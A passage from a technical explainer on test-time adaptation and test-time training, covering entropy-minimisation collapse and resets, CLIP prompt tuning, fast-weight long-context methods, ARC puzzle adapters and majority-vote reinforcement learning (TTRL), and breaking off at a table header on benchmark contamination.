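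The problem had not shown up in shorter tests of some methods. CoTTA scored 34.0% on the usual stream of corruptions, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, but only 14.9% on the easiest version of CCC.

Low confidence in the original predictions is only part of the explanation. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took a set of noisy images and removed the 45% that the model had classified correctly. They used Tent to adapt the model to the rest, then tested it on separate images. Its accuracy still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing.

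So entropy minimisation must do more than strengthen answers that were already right. The researchers looked at the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image. At first, the embeddings of noisy images form tighter clusters near those of clean training images of the same class, and accuracy rises. With further training, the clusters usually become tighter still but drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls. The entropy loss does not prevent this drift, because it rewards tight clusters wherever they are.

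Collapse is also hard to notice without labels. In an experiment for the 2023 paper, the weights grew very large, which might have served as a warning, but only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Four remedies and a simple reset

Most remedies limit either what the model learns from or how far it can move:

- Selecting samples means skipping images with high entropy, and sometimes also images whose predictions resemble earlier ones.
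- Anchoring adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.
- Averaging keeps a second "teacher" model whose weights are a slow average of the adapting model's. The teacher supplies the labels, so one bad batch has less effect on them.
- Resetting restores some or all of the original weights.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also describes SAR, which searches for weights in a flat region of the entropy loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

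RDumb, the method the 2023 paper is named after, restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table compares its percentage accuracy on CCC with that of more elaborate methods.

| Method | Protection against collapse | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New mean and deviation only | Nothing carries over between batches | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
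| Tent | None | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | Averaging; resets 0.1% of weights at each step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | Sample selection | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | Sample selection and anchoring | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | Sample selection and full resets | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The last three methods use the same entropy loss, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. Sample selection alone collapses on the two harder versions, and adding either anchoring or resetting prevents this. But anchoring was less reliable than resetting across networks. When the network was a vision transformer instead, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium version, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

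Resetting loses little accuracy because adaptation is fast. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, then declined more slowly than it had improved. Accuracy is therefore near its peak for most of each cycle.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after every reset, a serious fault in a system people need to rely on at all times, and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. The second objection seems weaker, at least for corrupted images, because intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7% when the RDumb researchers chose their setting. The first is harder to answer, because a car's vision system shouldn't get worse every 64,000 frames, and an average over millions of images hides these drops.

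RDumb also falls short of continuous learning in the demanding sense, because it keeps nothing it learns for longer than one cycle. It still beat methods designed for long streams, which suggests that in 2023 those methods were accumulating little of lasting value.

### Adapting CLIP to one image

The classifiers above learned a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a foundation model from OpenAI, can work with any list. As Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, it learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give an image and its matching text similar vectors. To classify a picture, a program writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP calculates

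$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(f_x,\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(f_x,\,t_c)/\tau}}$$

where f_x is the image's vector, t_y is the vector of the sentence for class y, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match.

The wording of the sentence affects CLIP's predictions, and *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (TPT; Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) adjusts it for each image. TPT makes many randomly altered views of the image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, since a crop may have cut out the object. It averages the predictions for these views and takes a gradient step to lower the entropy of the average. This step changes the vectors that represent "a photo of a" but leaves CLIP's own weights fixed, so TPT is a form of TTA only if the prompt vectors count as weights.

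Averaging the predictions before minimising entropy pushes the views to agree. Suppose one view gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, with "cat" as the only alternative. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.33, but their average is 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69. Making each view more confident in its own answer would leave the average at 50:50, so the prompt has to bring the two views closer together to lower the entropy. TPT also resets the prompt for every image, so mistakes can't accumulate.

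TPT raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points across several kinds of natural shift. The largest gain was 6.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. TPT roughly matched earlier methods that tuned the prompt on labelled ImageNet pictures.

### Testing the methods under the same conditions

Many variations on TPT followed, and their developers often compared them with baseline figures copied from other papers. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran 15 methods themselves on 15 datasets, with the same versions of CLIP and the same sentence template. They also used the same altered views for all the methods that adapt to one image at a time. The other seven methods learn from a stream of images.

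On ten datasets of specialised categories, such as aircraft and flowers, one version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy and TPT averaged 57.8%. None of the newer single-image methods did better than TPT. On five ImageNet-type datasets, CLIP averaged 44.2%, TPT 47.2% and the best newer method 47.5%. Three years of work had therefore improved little on TPT in these tests. TPT was less competitive when used with another version of CLIP, so it isn't always the best choice.

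Adaptation also combined poorly with supervised training. When Sheng and colleagues used CoOp to tune CLIP's prompt on labelled ImageNet pictures, TPT added only 0.9 points on the specialised datasets, compared with 2.0 without CoOp. With a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist deliberately misleading images, TPT lowered accuracy slightly, as did almost every other single-image method. The supervised training may already have made some of the corrections that adaptation would otherwise make.

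Along with the gains, TPT made CLIP's confidence less reliable. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. On the ImageNet-type datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.1 points for CLIP and 16.4 for TPT. This increase is predictable because TPT's loss rewards confidence, and it matters to anyone who uses the stated confidence to decide when a person should check the answer.

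### Multimodal language models

CLIP condenses each picture into one vector, but a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about a picture in words, reads a long sequence of visual tokens, each representing a small patch. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether adaptation still works for such models. They tested three models with 2 to 4 billion weights on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, applying the 15 standard corruptions to the pictures at the highest severity.

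They left the weights fixed and corrected the model's activations instead. For each feature, the correction is

$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This correction resembles the part of Tent that produced most of its improvement on CIFAR. Here it had very little effect, even when the researchers applied it most strongly to the layers that had shifted furthest.

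| Model | Points lost to corruption | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.3 | 1.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 10.4 | 1.6 |

A separate test helps explain why. The researchers averaged each picture's visual tokens into one vector and trained a simple classifier to recognise five types of scene from it. Corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. Noise changes each patch differently, but averaging cancels most of these differences and leaves a similar shift for every picture. The language model reads the tokens separately, so it still receives all the differences.

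Even a small network trained on matched pairs of clean and corrupted pictures, which no deployed system would have, recovered at most a quarter of the loss. But it corrected each token without using the rest of the picture. A method that used the whole picture might do better, and larger models might behave differently.

Piórczyński and colleagues did not run Tent, but they tested the assumption behind it on the Qwen model by measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score was 0.68 for clean pictures and 0.59 for noisy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 168 questions that the model got right with clean pictures but wrong with noise, its confidence was clearly higher in a wrong option, so increasing that confidence would only have reinforced the mistake.

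Multiple-choice questions cause a further difficulty because the answer "A" means something different in each one, so confidence in it on one question is no evidence about the next. In an ordinary classifier, evidence about a label such as "dog" can build up over a stream of pictures because the label means the same thing for every picture.

### Where adaptation still helps

Adaptation works best when a corruption affects the whole picture in a similar way. Even for the multimodal models, the correction recovered more than half of the loss from altered contrast in two of the three cases. It did not help with pixelation or JPEG compression, which damage fine detail.

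For an ordinary classifier that receives its images in batches, recalculating the means and standard deviations is a sensible first step. It needs no gradient, and in the CCC comparison it was more accurate than the unadapted model at every level of difficulty. Gradient steps with regular resets added another 3 to 11 points, so they are worth using if the user can tolerate temporary drops in accuracy.

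Some of the larger gains for CLIP-type models came without any gradient steps. The ZERO method takes a majority vote among the most confident views of an image. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 45.1% to 61.8% but lowered the average on the specialised datasets from 73.9% to 71.4%. Majority votes can also serve as a reward for language models.

Test-time adaptation can also help CLIP classify streams of unusual images. CLIP correctly classified 23.7% of the satellite pictures in one dataset, and a method that stores features from earlier pictures raised this to 37.8%. In a further test, Sheng and colleagues mixed in pictures with tiny changes designed to fool CLIP. The method's accuracy on the satellite pictures fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, below the 23.1% CLIP achieved without adapting, possibly because the method had stored the misleading pictures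 as examples to learn from.

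## Training a language model on its own prompt: ARC puzzles and long documents

Tent has to train an image classifier on its own guesses, but a language model's prompt often contains real answers. The model can train on the solutions to worked examples in the prompt or, if the prompt is a long document, on predicting each token from the ones before it. Both cases can use the same next-token loss as pretraining or SFT, which a model can't lower just by becoming more confident.

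An early version of the idea was to train the model on text similar to the prompt instead of the prompt itself. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) searched the Pile, a large text collection, for passages close to the test input. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2025), they typically took one gradient step on each of about 20 passages instead of adding the passages to the prompt. They tested models with 117 million to 1.3 billion weights on 22 kinds of text. The training substantially reduced perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss). But it was slow, and the team that tried to reproduce the results could test only parts of the data.

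### One adapter for each puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. It gets two attempts and no credit for a partly correct answer.

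Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, began with ordinary SFT of Llama models on synthetic puzzles. During the test, their program then did the following for each puzzle:

1. It left out one example pair at a time and turned it into a question. Three pairs A, B and C give three training tasks: solve C using A and B, solve B using A and C, and solve A using B and C. Changing the order of the examples gives more.
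2. It multiplied these tasks by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and so on, up to a limit of 250 tasks.
3. It trained a new LoRA on the tasks for two passes.
4. It had the adapted model solve several rotated and flipped versions of the real question, turned the answers back and took a vote.
5. It discarded the LoRA before the next puzzle.

The vote had two stages, choosing the three most common answers within each transformation and then the two most common overall.

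To measure how much each part of the training contributed, the researchers ran a 1-billion-weight model on 80 puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | about 5 |
| Complete method | 29 |
| Without transformations in training | 13 |
| Training on single pairs, without other examples in the prompt | 18 |
| One LoRA shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| No loss on the other examples' outputs | 26 |

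Removing the transformations hurt performance the most, understandably, since it left only a handful of examples to train on. Training on single pairs caused the second-largest drop, because they give the model correct answers but no practice in working out a rule from other examples, which the test requires. The shared LoRA probably did worse because the puzzles all look alike but follow different rules, so an update that helps with one can hurt performance on another.

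Voting also produced a large improvement in accuracy, which was only modest for answers from any single transformation. The two-stage vote came close to the best possible result, which would be to pick the right answer whenever the model had produced it.

On the full public set of 400 puzzles, an 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The second figure includes the effect of voting, so the gradient steps probably account for somewhat less than the whole gain. Another team's fine-tuned model reached 53.0% with the same method, and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, compared with 60.2% for the average person.

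The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they chose settings using 80 of the public puzzles, and that Llama might have seen public puzzles in pretraining. The hidden set is therefore the better guide to how well the method handles new puzzles.

The method also works on language tasks. The researchers gave the model ten examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks. Accuracy averaged 50.5% with the examples only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model was also trained on them. A LoRA shared across tasks did even better, because the instructions clearly distinguish the tasks and some of the tasks are related. But accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest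 that training on input-output pairs helps little with problems that need step-by-step calculation.

Adapting the model to 100 ARC puzzles and solving them took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. That is acceptable in a competition but far too slow for a chat assistant.

### ARC scores in late 2026

The competition has since moved on to a second, harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, states that at least two people with no special training solved each puzzle. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, with the winner reaching 91.25%.

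Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several AI agents independently write programs that transform the grids and test them on the worked examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Programs have an advantage over grids predicted directly by a neural network because running them on the examples can reveal errors.

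The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a separate set of games in September, with a setup that lets it carry notes forward. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, though Faisal notes that this needed a special test setup.

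*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of two systems, continues the research on weight updates for ARC. But the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a strong model can learn a new game's rules without weight updates. This supports Lambert's side of the earlier dispute about continual learning, at least when the model can write down what it has learned. The comparison with 2024 is not a fair test of weight updates, because the underlying models have also become much stronger. Frieder's model has 176 billion weights, 22 times as many as Akyürek and colleagues' largest.

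### TTT-E2E: reading a document into the weights

Long documents raise a different problem. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier text. Full attention stores information about every earlier token and uses all of it to process each new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Sliding-window attention keeps the computation per token constant by looking back only a fixed distance, but the model then loses everything before the window.

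A third option is to update a subset of the model's weights, called fast weights, as it reads. These carry information from text that is no longer in the context window. Their number is fixed, so the compute per token doesn't grow with the document's length.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built such a system, TTT-E2E. Its sliding window covers 8K tokens, where K means roughly a thousand. After every batch of b = 1K tokens, the program takes a gradient step on how well the model predicted them:

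$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here W is the fast weights and ℓ_t is the next-token loss at position t. The updates apply to MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. Each block with an updated MLP layer also has a second, fixed one to protect what the model learned in pretraining. When the model writes a long answer, it updates the fast weights again after every 1K tokens it generates.

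Simply applying these updates to an ordinary model works badly. In a small experiment with attention removed, an ordinarily trained model gained very little from them. Tandon and colleagues therefore used meta-training, which chooses the starting weights W_0 for how well the model predicts text while it is being updated:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

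Ordinary pretraining would use W_0 in every term. Suppose one set of starting weights has a loss of 2.80 without updates and 2.75 with them, while another has 2.90 without and 2.60 with. The first set is better under the ordinary pretraining objective, and the second is better under the meta-training objective. Meta-training has to calculate how a change in W_0 would affect all the later gradient steps, which requires taking gradients of gradients. In the small experiment, meta-training made the model almost as good as one with full attention.

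The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Its average loss was lower than that of a full-attention transformer at every length up to 128K tokens, and at 128K it processed text 2.7 times as fast. Other designs with fixed compute per token did worse as texts got longer. The main drawback was that training was 3.4 times slower than with full attention on 8K-token texts, the length used for most of the training.

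Most of the advantage over full attention appears early in the text, and some of it within the first 1K tokens, before any update, so memory of the document explains only part of the lower loss. Tandon and colleagues suggest that weights that will soon be updated only have to suit the current text, whereas fixed weights have to suit everything that might follow.

The result is much less favourable on a recall test, in which the researchers hid a pass key in a long text and asked the model to find it. The table shows the share of correct answers.

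| Length of text | Share inside the 8K window | Full attention | Sliding window only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32K | 25% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 13% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 128K | 6% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

TTT-E2E's scores closely follow the share of the text inside the window. The model apparently found the key when attention could still reach it and almost never otherwise, so the fast weights contributed nothing measurable to this task. Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant. An arbitrary key is such a detail, so the method seems to retain information that helps predict a book's next sentences but not a code that someone may ask for later.

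### In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP: adapting existing models

Meta-training from scratch is impractical for anyone who wants to use a model that already exists. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, instead turned part of an existing model into fast weights. An MLP layer ends by multiplying a list of activations z by a matrix W. In-Place TTT updates this matrix in some of the layers after each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens:

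$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chunk}} v_t z_t^{\top}$$

Here v_t is a target that the program builds from the tokens around position t, including the ones that come next. The effect is easiest to see with a single update. When the layer later receives activations z′, its output is

$$(W + \eta\,v z^{\top})\,z' = Wz' + \eta\,(z\cdot z')\,v$$

so the output shifts towards v in proportion to how similar z′ is to z. Suppose a contract says "the tenant, Okafor". When "tenant" comes up again, the activations resemble the earlier ones, and the update makes "Okafor" a little more likely. Unrelated words have a z · z′ near zero and are hardly affected.

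The model still needs some training before such updates help. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with fast weights on about 35 billion more tokens, and gave a second copy the same training without them. They tested both on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks such as finding planted facts and tracking variables. Fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K, and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256K, which is twice the length of the longest training text. At 4K, they lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1%. The updates added very little to reading time or memory use in the researchers' measurements. Unlike TTT-E2E, these models kept full attention, so the fast weights only had to supplement it.

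Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the target. (This is a different Ouyang from the one behind InstructGPT.) Their method, TTT-NTP, uses the model's own internal state at the next token, h_{t+1}, passed through a learned matrix P:

$$v_t = P\,h_{t+1}$$

That state already reflects everything the model has read so far. TTT-NTP also calculates the update differently during use. After reading the prompt, the program finds a single change ΔW that fits all the targets as closely as possible without becoming too large:

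$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\sum_t \big\|v_t - (W+\Delta W)\,z_t\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

The sum covers at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. This problem has an exact solution, so iterative gradient steps are unnecessary. The program applies the change, generates the answer and then restores the original weights.

The table shows RULER scores averaged over lengths from 4K to 32K. The models in the last three columns had the same amount of additional training.

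| Model | Original | More training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT does worse here than the original model in every case, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. But the additional training itself harmed the three larger models, so In-Place TTT started at a disadvantage. The training was also much shorter, at 2 billion tokens for Qwen3-4B compared with Feng and colleagues' 35 billion. The comparison is therefore good evidence that TTT-NTP needs less training, but weaker evidence that In-Place TTT doesn't work.

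The choice of target seems to explain much of TTT-NTP's advantage. With the same update method, using the next internal state as the target scored about five points or more above each of three targets that blended several neighbouring positions, at every length. The update method also matters. When Ouyang, Cai and Hu applied the simple sum to the whole prompt at once, Llama's average fell to 12.6 because the most frequent patterns dominated the update.

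On multiple-choice questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama's accuracy from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral's from 26.5% to 30.2%. The test had only 215 questions, so Llama's gain amounts to 12 more correct answers. These gains are encouraging but could shrink in a larger test.

### The cost of giving each user different weights

A company that serves a language model usually processes many requests together. The processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can serve every request in the batch (see *Latency, throughput & batching*). This only works for weights that the requests share. If two users' fast weights differ, the processor has to read and apply each set separately.

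TTT-E2E's 760-million-weight model has 88 million fast weights. At two bytes each, they take up 176 megabytes per user, so the private weights of nine users need more memory than the entire shared model. Full attention also stores private data for each user, which can exceed 176 megabytes for a very long document. But that data starts small and grows with the text, whereas the first update to the fast weights requires a full private copy. TTT-E2E therefore suits a few users with very long documents better than many users with medium-length conversations.

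Low-rank adapters like those in the ARC experiment take less space. But with any of these methods, the serving software has to track which update belongs to which customer, since a mistake could let one customer's document influence another's answers. In-Place TTT resets between documents partly to prevent such leaks.

### Does a lower loss mean the model has learned something?

Feng and colleagues call In-Place TTT a promising step towards continual learning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Perplexity* that such results are often evidence for something narrower than continual learning. Consecutive passages of a document share a topic, names and style, so training on one passage can improve predictions for the next without storing any fact in a form the model can use later. An assistant would need to store facts this way if, for example, a user mentioned an allergy once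 and expected it to affect a restaurant suggestion the following week.

Song and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a model has learned in this lasting sense should remove the original text and test whether the model

- can recall the information when asked directly;
- can still do so when the question uses different words, or comes after a delay;
- gives the same answers as before to unrelated questions;
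- replaces the information when someone corrects it;
- does better in some respect than a system that saves the same information as text and looks it up.

An experiment with made-up access codes showed the gap between loss and recall. For each code, the researchers took one gradient step with LoRA on a sentence stating it, removed the sentence and asked for the code. In Qwen3 models of three sizes, the loss on the correct answer to a direct question fell by 0.50 to 0.67, so the probability of a typical answer token rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Yet none of the models produced any correct codes in 48 attempts. If a token's probability rises from 1% to 2%, a model that always writes the most probable token will still write a different one.

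With a stronger update, the smallest model recalled 72.9% of the codes when asked directly and 54.2% when the question was reworded, but its success rate on the tests of unrelated behaviour fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. Looking up the saved sentence instead worked in all 48 cases, though the search failed when the researchers added misleading sentences with similar wording.

One step of LoRA is a weak method, and Song and colleagues accept that better methods might pass their tests. Their experiment shows that a lower loss isn't sufficient evidence of recall, but it doesn't rule out recall through weight updates. The table compares the systems in this section against Song and colleagues' first and easiest test.

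| System | Can the model still see the text when it answers? | How long the change lasts | Closest evidence of recall from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC adapters | Yes, the examples stay in the prompt | One puzzle | None |
| TTT-E2E | Only the last 8K tokens | One text | Finds 6% of keys at 128K, no better than the window alone |
| In-Place TTT | Yes, in the main tests | One document | Gains in models with a sliding window |
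| TTT-NTP | Yes, through full attention | One answer | None |

The In-Place TTT result comes from a separate experiment with 4-billion-weight models trained from scratch. The model with only a sliding window scored 9.9% on RULER at 8K tokens, and adding fast weights raised the score to 26.8%. This suggests that the fast weights carried some usable information from text outside the window, although the gain had mostly disappeared at 16K.

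None of the experiments on the four systems removed the text, waited and then asked a reworded question, and none tested a correction. Ouyang, Cai and Hu checked general knowledge and common sense, and average scores changed by no more than about a point. But they ran this check after the additional training, not after an update to a particular prompt. The experiments on all four systems compare the method with a model that reads the same text without weight updates, which covers part of the last test.

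For some purposes these omissions don't matter. Someone who wants a puzzle solved or a contract summarised doesn't need the model to remember it next week, and discarding the change also prevents errors from slowly building up, as they did when Tent ran on long streams. Tandon and colleagues set out to predict long texts without recalling every detail, and their results indicate that they succeeded. A lasting memory would require updates that store a fact in many usable forms without damaging what else the model has learned. One approach is to train on several rewordings and implications of the fact instead of a single sentence. SEAL, which a later section covers, teaches a model to write its own training data of this kind.

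## Reinforcement learning at test time: TTRL and TTT-Discover

A model can attempt a competition problem many times, even though the problem comes with no worked examples or long text to train on. If something can score the attempts, reinforcement learning can make the better ones more likely. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) scores an answer by whether it agrees with the model's other answers. TTT-Discover, a method for open research problems, scores each solution with a program that measures its quality.

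### GRPO

TTRL normally updates the model with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a separate value function to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

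where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and the rest of the update works much as in PPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the value function saves memory, but developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

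### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) applies GRPO to questions without known answers. For each question, it samples 64 solutions from the model and treats their most common final answer as correct. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. It then trains the model on 32 of the 64 solutions and repeats the process with the updated model.

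Suppose the program samples only eight solutions, and five of them agree. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

| Final answer | Solutions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so every number in the table is the same whether the right answer is 12 or 15. Training makes 12 more likely in both cases. If the right answer is 15, training makes the model less likely to give it.

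Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority often does less harm than this. When a 7-billion-weight model first tried AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly earned 0, which the researchers call a "lucky hit".

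The 92% overstates how good the training signal is, though. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the majority answers carry half of the total weight however few they are. The most common answer made up 16.6% of this model's predictions on average. At that share, each majority answer has an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45, so training still strongly reinforces the majority answer when it is wrong.

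### TTRL's results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, MATH-500 covers a range of difficulty, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table shows percentage accuracy for a single attempt, before and after TTRL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
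| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL produced large gains in mathematics but small ones in science. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so it had not just memorised its own majority answers. On MATH-500, TTRL performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers.

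A natural benchmark for TTRL is the starting model's majority vote, which requires no change to the weights. A model that only learned to give its original majority answers could not exceed that vote's accuracy. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its original majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes improving as the model does, which gives better labels for the next round.

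### Does TTRL only sharpen existing answers?

A common objection is that this training strengthens the model's existing preferences without adding new ability. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar result for reinforcement learning with a trained reward model. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples, but not the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K.

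He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically why a majority reward has this effect. (Zuo is also the first-listed author of *TTRL*.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty, which here limits how far each round moves the model from the previous one. If training reached the optimum in every round, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

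$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\rightarrow\; e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts with five votes out of eight would rise from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds. Real training takes smaller steps but moves in the same direction. He et al. prove that p approaches 1 as long as the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

Under those conditions, TTRL could never beat the starting model's majority vote. Since it did, the majority answer must have changed on some questions. Two further experiments by He and colleagues suggest how. In the first, they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy, similar to Tent's loss, instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on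 one. But when they trained it on problems where the answers it favoured were mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

So training on a question can help the model answer others even if it still gets that question wrong. Some of the improvement is probably just better presentation. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, TTRL raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2% and cut the average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model could presumably do much of this mathematics already, but rambled or failed to finish. On the hardest questions, where it would have needed more new ability, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

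Sharpening is still useful if it lets a model answer correctly in one attempt questions that previously took a vote among 64. But when He and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 problems, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the true answer only at first. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some rewards for confidence instead led to very short answers, and others to repetitive text. Training on small sets of questions was safer, which favours test-time use over large-scale training.

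### Had the models seen the questions before?

Another objection is that some models' pretraining data included the benchmark questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they completed the rest word for word. The table lists these percentages beside the points gained with TTRL.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Qwen's TTRL gain | Llama-3.1-8B completes | Llama's TTRL gain |
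|---|---|---|---|---|
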